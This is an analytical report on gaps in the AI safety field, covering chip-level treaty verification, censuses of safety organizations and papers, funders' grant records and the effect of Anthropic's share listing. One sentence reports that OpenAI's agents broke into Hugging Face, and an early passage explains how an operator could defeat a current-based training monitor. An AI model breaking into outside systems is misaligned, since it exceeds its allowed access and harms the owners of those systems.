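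An inspector can also measure a chip's electric current to check what it is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor coil around a chip's power supply and recorded more than 23 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or answering queries. A monitoring program that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

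These results are impressive for an external device, but the monitor has to be trained on a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making that recording, the monitor can miss later training. The inspector would therefore need another way to confirm that the first recording contains only permitted work. Tests on a single chip also don't show how well the method would work in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

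The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would put a secure processor next to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could check the chip's work against agreed rules and, in some versions, stop the chip from breaking them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also describes a milder arrangement, in which states fit the devices to a large share of their data centre chips and use them only to prove compliance. If one state stopped supplying proof, the others would probably stop complying too.

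Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered $2 million to $10 million in initial funding to help found an organization that would build FlexHEGs, with the goal of working devices within two to three years. It acknowledged that tamper-proofing won't stop a state that doesn't mind being caught from breaking the device. The best target is a state that would like to cheat but very much wants to avoid detection, because the device only has to make cheating too risky for it. Longview also warned that suspicions of hidden backdoors in the hardware could be a serious obstacle to trust.

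None of this is ready to deploy. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, verification tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on.

### Why treaty verification stayed on the funder's list

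Luke Muehlhauser's late-2025 list of "massive gaps" included technology for verifying AI treaties. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also listed "agreement verification technology" among the projects that needed founders. Some work was under way by then, so the gap was one of scale. That same month, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss verification methods (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Three months later, Perrigo (2026) described the builders as "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. Cankaya called the existing effort "not nearly enough" in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

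Part of the explanation is that hardware is expensive. A FlexHEG organization could have used up all the money Longview expected to give away in its 2025 call. Cost is a weaker explanation for late 2026, since Coefficient Giving offers $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization and $20 million to more than $200 million for larger efforts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders. The same page says Coefficient is particularly keen on people who have built complex hardware or security-critical systems. Such people are rare in AI safety, whose fellowships mostly train machine learning researchers, and they can earn a great deal at chip companies. Some of the work will also take years regardless of funding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that parts of the research must be done in sequence and so need to begin early.

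A nonprofit also can't put its design into the world's AI chips. Longview asked for devices that would fit existing Nvidia chips, but acknowledged that the big chip makers might design and make the final versions. It therefore wanted outsiders to produce add-ons, prototypes and answers to technical questions. This work is useful, but it leaves a founder dependent on companies that may not want the product.

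The argument over chip tracking shows how hard it can be to learn what chip makers can do. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the US government give Nvidia a defence contract to design verification devices and use its emergency powers to make the company prioritize the work. That would solve the engineering problem better than a grant could, but China would find a device from a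 US defence contractor even harder to trust.

The lack of a customer probably holds back treaty verification more than dependence on chip makers does. Location checks also depend on Nvidia, yet they have a start-up, a draft standard, detailed cost estimates and a bill in Congress. They also have a customer, because the US government wants to enforce rules it already has, whereas there is no treaty to verify. The comparison is imperfect because timing a signal is much easier than proving what a chip computed, but some verification work might attract customers in the same way. Cankaya suggests that AI providers could use it to prove that they ran the model a customer paid for.

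Governments may be reluctant to negotiate a treaty they can't check. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. They never settled the number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. A working inspection device could let the US and China agree on more. Cankaya doubts that verification alone would change the minds of governments that currently prefer to accelerate AI, but argues that finished research could matter enormously if they changed their minds for other reasons.

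In July 2026, a letter called for international coordination to build verification tools, according to Fortune (2026). In September, fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) described a concrete proposal that was much more modest than a treaty. The two governments would warn each other about accidents, which they could do without letting anyone inspect their data centres.

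If the two governments did agree to a pause, demand would probably appear almost immediately, because companies with idle data centres would want to buy a device that let them switch their chips back on. But the technology takes years to develop. Until there is an agreement, philanthropists and governments have to fund most of the work, and a founder has to accept that the main customers may never appear.

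## What counts of organizations, staff and papers show

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a census of AI safety organizations and their staff, does not include Amodo or Lucid Computing, two firms working on ways to verify AI agreements. Someone using it to look for gaps could easily conclude that nobody was building verification hardware. Counts like this give a fair idea of the field's size but are much less reliable for identifying what it lacks.

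### The 2025 census

McAleese searched for organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that writes research reports, and estimated their staff from their websites. For organizations that also do other things, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. The two resulting tables list 70 technical organizations, which do research on AI systems themselves, and 45 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. Together they have about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, compared with McAleese's estimate of 400 in 2022.

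The first version listed Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese later replaced these with a single entry of 30, and the technical total fell from 645 to 629. The corrected text also raises the non-technical total to 49 organizations and 500 FTE, although the table still shows 45 and 489. These differences don't change the overall total much, but most of the organizations in the tables have fewer than 20 people, the size of the Apart Research error.

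The technical table shows how quickly evaluations grew. METR has 31 FTE, Apollo Research 19 and the UK AI Security Institute 50. All three were founded in 2023, according to the table, and together they have 100 of the 629 technical FTE, about one in six. In the non-technical table, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports employees who report dangers at AI companies, has five people. AI Lab Watch, the only organization that McAleese classifies as a watchdog, has one.

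McAleese's categories are rough. For example, Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047, is listed under "governance" rather than "advocacy", so a count of the advocacy rows leaves out one of the better-known advocacy groups.

### How fast the field has grown

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the data on technical organizations from 2010 to 2025. The number of organizations grew by 24 percent a year, doubling about every 3.2 years, and their staff grew by 21 percent a year, doubling about every 3.6. A straight line fitted the data on non-technical organizations well, but McAleese still gives a growth rate of about 30 percent a year. That figure must be some kind of average, because percentage growth falls over time when the same number is added each year.

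The growth rate for technical staff is probably too low. The table gives only one staff figure for each organization, so McAleese seems to have counted each at its 2025 size from the year it was founded. This method gives 386 technical FTE for 2022, but McAleese's estimate at the time was about 300. Most organizations start small, so the method overstates how many staff the field had in earlier years.

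The comparison with 2022 probably overstates growth, at least for non-technical work, which appears to have grown from 100 to 500 FTE in three years. Organizations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTE in the non-technical table, so either they nearly tripled in size or the earlier estimate left out many of their staff. Non-technical work did grow, though. McAleese found 45 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, although some may have been doing the same work before they adopted the tag.

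One reader thought the technical curves were starting to flatten in 2025. McAleese replied that the data stopped in September and so missed organizations founded later that year. A census also usually undercounts the newest organizations because they are the hardest to find.

### People the census missed or counted twice

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI raised the more basic objection that the census counts only people at AI safety organizations, though many people do safety work elsewhere. A university researcher may work almost entirely on safety without using that label. The Berkeley researcher also thought the census left out many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label, and estimated that the center had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had counted 10. McAleese agreed that the census used staff at safety organizations as a stand-in for the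 size of the field.

Some of the census's staff counts are too high. It lists 25 FTE for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the governance of very powerful AI.

The contractor who mapped the field for MATS in spring 2026 attempted a more thorough count, covering every organization's headcount and yearly spending. MATS planned to publish the results later in the year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* disagree with McAleese's tables in several places:

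- McAleese gave the China AI Safety and Development Association 10 FTE. The contractor describes it as a network of existing institutions with no staff and almost no budget.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, with 34 employees, is missing from McAleese's tables, although only a few of the organizations in them are larger.
- Safe Superintelligence, the company led by Ilya Sutskever, is also missing. The contractor put its staff at about 50, but its public output was a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants, so nobody outside can say how many of them work on safety.

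The contractor also found that one person can be counted at several organizations. Nick Fitz, for example, had a senior position at four, including Lucid Computing. Ryan Kidd of MATS explained that Fitz had funded many safety organizations and often became a leader or adviser at them. Headcounts can also miss contractors, such as the person doing the mapping, who was not in any organization's headcount.

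Deciding how much of a mixed organization to count is just as hard. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles expenses for 26 research groups and pays some researchers' living costs, but some of its projects have nothing to do with AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, spends an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its money and effort on people studying AI risk. The contractor expects such cases to become far more common as AI safety becomes an ordinary concern, so counting will probably get harder.

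Many other organizations turned out to be little more than a website with a statement of the problem and an email address. Even these are hard to judge from outside. The contractor gave one as an example, then heard that it might be quietly doing some work.

A continuously updated database could avoid some of these problems. Trace, a database of AI safety grants run by the funding platform Manifund, shows the source and date of a staff figure. For example, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 12 people, links to the center's staff page and gives the date October 2026. A reader can check that figure in a minute, unlike a guess about what share of a large institute works on safety.

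### Papers at machine learning conferences

Counting papers avoids the bias towards organizations with "AI safety" in their mission statement. Researchers with a grant from BlueDot Impact used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

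The group then searched the papers for links to known safety organizations, fellowships and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the group could get had one, or 16 percent. The search missed an estimated tenth of the links, but correcting for that would barely change the result. Most safety research at these conferences now comes from people whom a census of safety organizations would miss.

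This supports the Berkeley researcher's objection, but the model counted work on making image classifiers or chatbots resistant to malicious inputs, which may have little to do with catastrophic risk. The group considered scoring each paper's relevance to such risks but found that language models were poor at judging it.

Counts of conference papers understate how much work goes into testing for dangerous capabilities. Only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers, about 2 percent, were on this topic. Yet evaluation is one of the field's best-staffed areas, and the three evaluation bodies have 16 percent of the technical staff in McAleese's census. Evaluators mostly write reports for companies, governments and the public rather than conference papers.

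### What AI companies publish

Philanthropists may not need to pay for research that companies are already doing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nearly two-thirds were on two subjects: better ways to train models with human feedback, and interpretability (looking inside models).

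The table compares some of their counts with those from the conferences. The two studies defined their categories separately, so only large differences mean much.

| Subject | Company papers, 2022–24 (of 80) | Conference safety papers, 2019–26 (of 2,328) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | 657 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 298 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 9 | 55 |
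| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault, for study) | 1 | 5 |
| Safety where several AI systems interact | 0 | 45 |
| Control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 0 | 9 |

A low count could mean that companies were doing the work without publishing it, since publishing may help competitors or attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Companies have good reason to study training with human feedback, for example, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people. The researchers identified three subjects with few or no papers where companies' incentives were unlikely to grow much: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design, which includes mathematical proofs that a system will behave in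 certain ways.

Considering incentives improved on counting papers alone. Control also had no company papers, but it wasn't among the three subjects. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had systems for monitoring their own AI agents, which METR has tested, so companies took up at least part of that work. Interactions between AI systems were the subject of 45 conference papers, so other researchers were giving them some attention even if companies were not.

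In the article *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest argued that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps. The original study was more cautious, warning that its results alone could not identify good funding opportunities, because a funder would also need to know whether the research was promising, whether it might do harm and whether the funder was well placed to support it. The study's counts had already changed once because its code had wrongly left out some relevant papers.

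### Research on AI in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for different gaps, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper. By this count, the universities had written more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but the companies' papers had about 50 percent more citations.

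They then searched all titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and AI systems' influence on people's behaviour. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. After adjusting for authorship, they found 22 papers on auditing, disclosure and standards. They found none on users becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them, even though Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

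The counts depend heavily on the search terms. For medicine, the study searched for words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper about a chatbot misdiagnosing patients if the abstract used none of them. It would also miss a paper by a medical school outside the six universities. The low counts for auditing and addiction are more convincing because they fit other evidence. As late as 2026, for example, AI companies were only beginning to let auditors work inside them.

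Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that focuses on the model itself rather than on how people use it. Many people in AI safety would reply that they study catastrophic risks because those matter most, and that other researchers study bias and copyright. Counting papers can't settle that disagreement. But both sides could agree that outside researchers can't properly study how people use AI products without seeing the usage records that companies hold. Founding another research institute wouldn't help much unless companies gave it access to those records.

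### Where new researchers are heading

Organizations and papers mostly reflect decisions made a year or more ago. Fellowship projects give an earlier signal. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) sorted the projects and mentors of MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Pivotal by theme to see what work the field was "betting on" in training its next researchers.

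These lists show what mentors want to supervise, which may differ from what the field needs. The programmes also vary greatly in size, so a simple count of projects can mostly reflect the largest one. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 projects in a single round. A part-time SPAR project takes far less of a person's time than a full-time MATS fellowship but would count the same.

A subject may also look neglected just because its funding is recent and researchers haven't started working on it yet. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, found that money and research attention rarely align and that one tends to lag the other by years.

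### Organizations that closed

McAleese's technical table gives a closing year for only three organizations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University. The closing year is 2024 for all three, and together they had 25 full-time-equivalent staff.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is still open, and also appears in the non-technical table as an advocacy organization with five people. But according to McAleese, it has ended its research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. The institute had 10 full-time-equivalent staff in that category, and the three remaining organizations have eight between them, so nobody seems to have replaced most of its work. Resolution, the theory organization founded in 2026, may take up part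 of it.

Other organizations had already taken over some of the Future of Humanity Institute's work. GovAI, which left the institute in 2021, has 40 FTE in the census, four times the institute's figure. It is harder to trace who took over the institute's broader research on humanity's long-term future. Forethought, with eight FTE, is probably the closest match in the census, but it isn't part of a major university, as the institute was.

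The NYU group had five FTE working on the safety of language models. Fourteen other organizations in the same category, including another group at NYU, have 82 in total, so the research continued. Doctoral students who wanted to do this work at NYU may still have lost something that a company's safety team couldn't replace.

The count of three closures among 70 organizations is almost certainly too low. Organizations that are still publishing and hiring are much easier to find through a web search than those that have stopped, and the non-technical table has no column for closures. The Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money in 2025, appears in neither table.

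Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research, is missing too. In 2023 it sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new company that makes an AI research assistant, and most of its staff moved there. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* questioned whether Ought's donors would be happy to have funded the start of a for-profit company. A reader who knew Elicit's founders thought the donors would be. The reader estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime and had since received $8 million for its Elicit shares, money it could give to other projects. The product's survival doesn't show that anyone continued the alignment research.

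### Reading a thin place on the map

McAleese counted five people supporting whistleblowers, so anyone who thinks the field has plenty of people dedicated to this would have to name some that McAleese missed. A low number is more persuasive when several counts agree on it, but only if they would miss different things. The company and conference counts both found very few papers on model organisms, for instance, but their agreement adds little because both would miss a blog post or an internal report.

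A low number can't show that more people are needed. Five people might be enough if only a few dozen employees ask for help each year, but far too few if hundreds do. Organizations listed under another heading may also do the same job. METR, which the census lists as an evaluator, has tracked AI companies' safety policies, so more than one person was watching companies even when AI Lab Watch was the only official watchdog.

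An area can also have many people and still not have enough. Evaluations had the equivalent of 100 full-time staff in 2025, more than most subjects in the census, but auditing the six companies that signed the White House accord could by itself take about 70 people.

It also matters why few people work in an area. Agent foundations has few people partly because an organization that knew the subject well stopped working on it. A funder should find out why it stopped before paying someone to start again. If nobody has ever tried something, a funder has no such warning, but also no evidence that it can work.

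Gaps are hardest to see when a count has no category for them. McAleese's tables have no category for incident reporting or for crisis channels between countries, both of which were on Muehlhauser's list, so only a reader who already knew about these areas would notice that they were missing.

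## What funders' records show

Funders usually record what each grant is for, so their records can reveal work that a census has no category for. The records also help show whether a task went undone because nobody would fund it.

### Who pays

The AI safety funder bulletin, compiled in 2026 from grant databases, announcements and job adverts, is the broadest source on philanthropic funding in the field. The table shows its estimates for AI safety alone.

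| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| AISTOF, a fund for urgent needs | 10 | no estimate | 1 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate | 1 |
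| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The columns add up to about $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 56 percent of the 2026 total. Its share falls mainly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Neither total includes what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety.

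The bulletin's compiler calls many of these numbers best guesses. Coefficient's $400 million counts only published grants from two of its funds, so the true figure is probably higher. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in a March 2026 letter that it made more than 200 grants for technical safety alone in 2025. The compiler found 226 published AI grants of all kinds. If those were all of Coefficient's AI grants, only about two dozen would have gone to policy work and field-building that year, which is very unlikely.

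The 2026 figures are projections. For Longview, the compiler doubled the rise in a running total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the compiler guessed how much of this would go to AI safety. The guess is generous if "AI safety" means preventing catastrophes, because the foundation's AI resilience programme also covers the technology's effects on young people.

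Coefficient's $1 billion roughly matches what Luke Muehlhauser said in May it expected to grant from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. Berger had been more cautious in March, warning that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because some teams would put their time into starting organizations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028.

Some money also appears twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which now makes grants of its own, and AISTOF gives partly through Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking, got its first money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. But all four funds are small, and leaving them out would raise Coefficient's share by only one or two percentage points.

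### What one funder won't pay for

When one funder supplies most of a field's money, the work it won't fund can become a gap. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that many AI safety organizations got about 80 percent of their budgets from Good Ventures, through Coefficient. He also listed what Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could suffer, and organizations tied to the rationalist community, such as the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list also included many think tanks outside the US, because they were wary of seeming to be under an American funder's influence.

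Each exclusion may have been sensible, but a group on that list had few other places to go. Coefficient has acknowledged this gap, estimating that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient wants to attract such donors, so it has a reason to make the opportunities sound good. But the estimate also implies that Coefficient's own money is going to less valuable work than it could find elsewhere, which a funder has little reason to exaggerate.

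The other funders favour different work. Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced AIs. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on a subject close to the last of these. Schmidt Sciences mostly pays academics, and the bulletin describes its broader AI programme as more about useful applications and faster progress than about safety.

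These differences matter less when funders give such unequal sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose agenda is perhaps the least welcome to AI companies, supplies less than 2 percent of the money expected in 2026.

Small funds can still matter a lot to someone with a new idea. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Coefficient published slightly fewer grants, averaging about $1.8 million. Someone who wants three months' pay to find out whether a project is worth doing is asking for an amount much closer to Manifund's average.

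### Where the money went

In 2024 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) spent $46 million on technical safety, with a heavy emphasis on evaluations. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team there for technical grants, admitted that a shortage of grantmakers had held this work back over the previous year or two. But Favaloro also said that when the staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent grants were ready to make.

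Open Philanthropy then asked for proposals in 2025. *A Call for AI Safety Research* explained its concern that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. The funder's technical giving rose to $157 million that year. Berger says this was because better models had made safety experiments more useful, so the field no longer lacked promising lines of research and could use more money and people.

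If the bulletin's $400 million included both the technical grants and the more than $150 million that Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away, less than $100 million would be left for AI governance and policy. This is only a rough estimate, because the team also supports work on other catastrophic risks and the $400 million leaves out unpublished grants. The public record is weakest on governance, which is also the area where people argue most about neglect.

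Several of the largest known grants since then have gone to research and measurement, including those to Resolution and Epoch AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports another, of $36 million, to Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. At all three recipients, experienced people were ready to spend the money. A crisis channel between governments had no such team, so no grant for one could appear in funders' records.

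### Too few people to assess grants

In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. Adding programme leaders and advisers raised the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

Other figures suggest that the estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers is about right. The bulletin's table lists 109 staff, but many of them do other jobs. Only about 33 of the 70 at Coefficient would be grantmakers, since the 11 people on its capacity-building team make up a third of its AI grantmakers. If 30 to 60 people assessed all the money in the table, each was responsible for $9 million to $18 million on average in 2025. In 2026, each would be responsible for $30 million to $59 million unless funders hired more grantmakers.

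Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to examine them. Ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason. Hazell's organization had been making grants for a decade, but Hazell found that even a week spent on a subject the team hadn't properly investigated could turn up exciting opportunities. This suggests that some gaps persist because no funder has looked into them.

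The best evidence that more staff would help comes from Coefficient's technical team. It tripled in about a year, to three grant investigators by November 2025, and its giving more than tripled. Staff thought the new grants did about as much good per dollar as the old ones, as one would expect if good proposals had been waiting for someone to read them. But the team had also published a large call for proposals and simplified its approvals, and the research had become more promising. The team was also judging its own grants, which were too recent for anyone to know much about their results.

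Much of a grantmaker's work is getting people to apply, so a shortage of grantmakers can look to a funder's staff like a shortage of projects. Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient's technical grants, spends most of his time trying to bring in better proposals, by describing research he would like to fund or urging applicants to be more ambitious. Favaloro's surprise at finding few grants ready to make may therefore be weaker evidence against a long queue than it seems.

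In January 2026, Coefficient closed its call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking. People with governance projects lost a way to apply, though the change might lead to new organizations a year or two later. Berger defends the general approach by arguing that many of Coefficient's best grants weren't options until somebody recruited a founder. A funder that only compares the applications it receives would never have considered them. He also warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", since they usually know more about their own work than the funder does.

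### Why funders can't simply hire more

Berger planned to add about 70 staff across Coefficient in 2026, but Muehlhauser said its AI teams routinely ended hiring rounds with fewer people than they wanted. The teams extended one deadline in May because too few people had applied. Some candidates think they could do as much good on a company's safety team, where they might earn millions of dollars a year. New graduates can do some grantmaking jobs well, according to Muehlhauser, but a team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

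Readers of Muehlhauser's appeal complained that the field often pleads for applicants and then rejects most of them. One pointed out that the successful young recruits he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford. If those examples reflect how Coefficient hires, Coefficient may be making its own shortage worse.

Other funders have tried to get more from the evaluators they have. Lightcone Commons lets donors rely on a shared group of evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them like, without committing anything in advance. The platform uses the method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed, but aims to run four rounds a year with less work for everyone. It has already completed its first round. The idea came from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, one of the sites on Todd's list of work that Good Ventures had dropped. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good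 Ventures, is nevertheless among the platform's first backers.

Astralis Foundation, a small funder, also promised a quick process for its $10 million programme on middle powers, with an application that takes under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. It said most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, which is enough to start an organization.

### Alexander's objection

The commenter who doubted Muehlhauser's account of the shortage was Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He gave Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as examples of groups that could each absorb another $10 million. Another reader noted that almost all of them had received money from Coefficient, mostly within the previous year, though perhaps not as much as $10 million each.

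The fund's temporary assessors direct millions of dollars, largely to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander's main argument was that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still lack money: it wanted other donors, its next project fell below Coefficient's bar, its needs had grown since the last grant, or it was waiting in the queue. More grantmakers would help with the last two. He said Coefficient was happy to support many of the fund's groups, but he knew things about some of the others that made him less keen. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which almost none of the fund's grants involve.

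That last point largely resolves the dilemma, because deciding whether METR could use more money is much easier than finding someone to start a new organization. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could be good at assessing existing organizations while Coefficient struggles to find founders for new ones.

But Alexander was right to question the claim that, without another grantmaker, millions of dollars will usually sit in an account for a year. Coefficient's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025 and ended the year with three investigators, or about 70 grants per investigator. Staff who work at that speed could presumably find a few days to consider larger grants to five groups they already know. If Coefficient leaves the money unspent, it has probably decided, perhaps rightly, that those groups should find other donors or that their plans aren't good enough, and a shortage of staff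 doesn't explain either decision.

By August 2026, three months after the exchange, METR had $71 million in commitments. This also supports Alexander, although some of the commitments may already have been under way in May. Muehlhauser had allowed for this too, noting that a group can seem short of money when a funder has approved a large grant but not yet made it public.

One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each group. This would take little effort. The fund could then support the groups that wanted a second donor and look more closely at those Coefficient had private doubts about.

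### FTX

AI safety funding has already risen and fallen suddenly once. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, set up a philanthropic Future Fund in 2022 and collapsed that November. One reader on the EA Forum recalled that the money available for AI safety had roughly doubled. People left well-paid jobs to start organizations, and within months the new funding was gone. Many more people then competed for about as much money as before, so funders could be much choosier. The reader guessed that FTX might have changed the career decisions of hundreds of people.

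Some groups also had to return grants they had already received. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, one source argues that donations from Anthropic employees don't carry this risk, because the donors earned their shares legitimately and nobody would have grounds to claw back the money even if the whole industry collapsed.

The collapse probably explains part of Muehlhauser's first reason. A director who remembers 2022 has good cause to want several funders, even when the largest is willing to pay for everything. The collapse may also have contributed to the closure of many field-building projects from 2022, which Ryan Kidd of MATS described. Some would have closed anyway, but a task that somebody was doing in mid-2022 could be an organizational gap again a year later, even if nobody had decided it mattered less.

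### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including an extra allotment for the banks that ran the sale. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. The company is also putting 5 percent of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund.

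According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the fund, staff pledges and company matches could together provide $156 billion. That total apparently doesn't include the founders' full pledge, since $112 billion plus 5 percent of $1.5 trillion would be $187 billion. Either total is many times what philanthropists have ever spent on AI safety.

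Charities don't expect much of this money straight away. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the reporter that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, which gives them an immediate tax deduction but allows them to leave the money there for years.

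It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are hoping for a share, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more than the bulletin's total forecast for 2026. The same few dozen people, and anyone they had trained by then, would have to find uses for it.

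The new money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Chen, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted had got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit most of the field's funders at once, whereas Good Ventures could keep giving when FTX failed.

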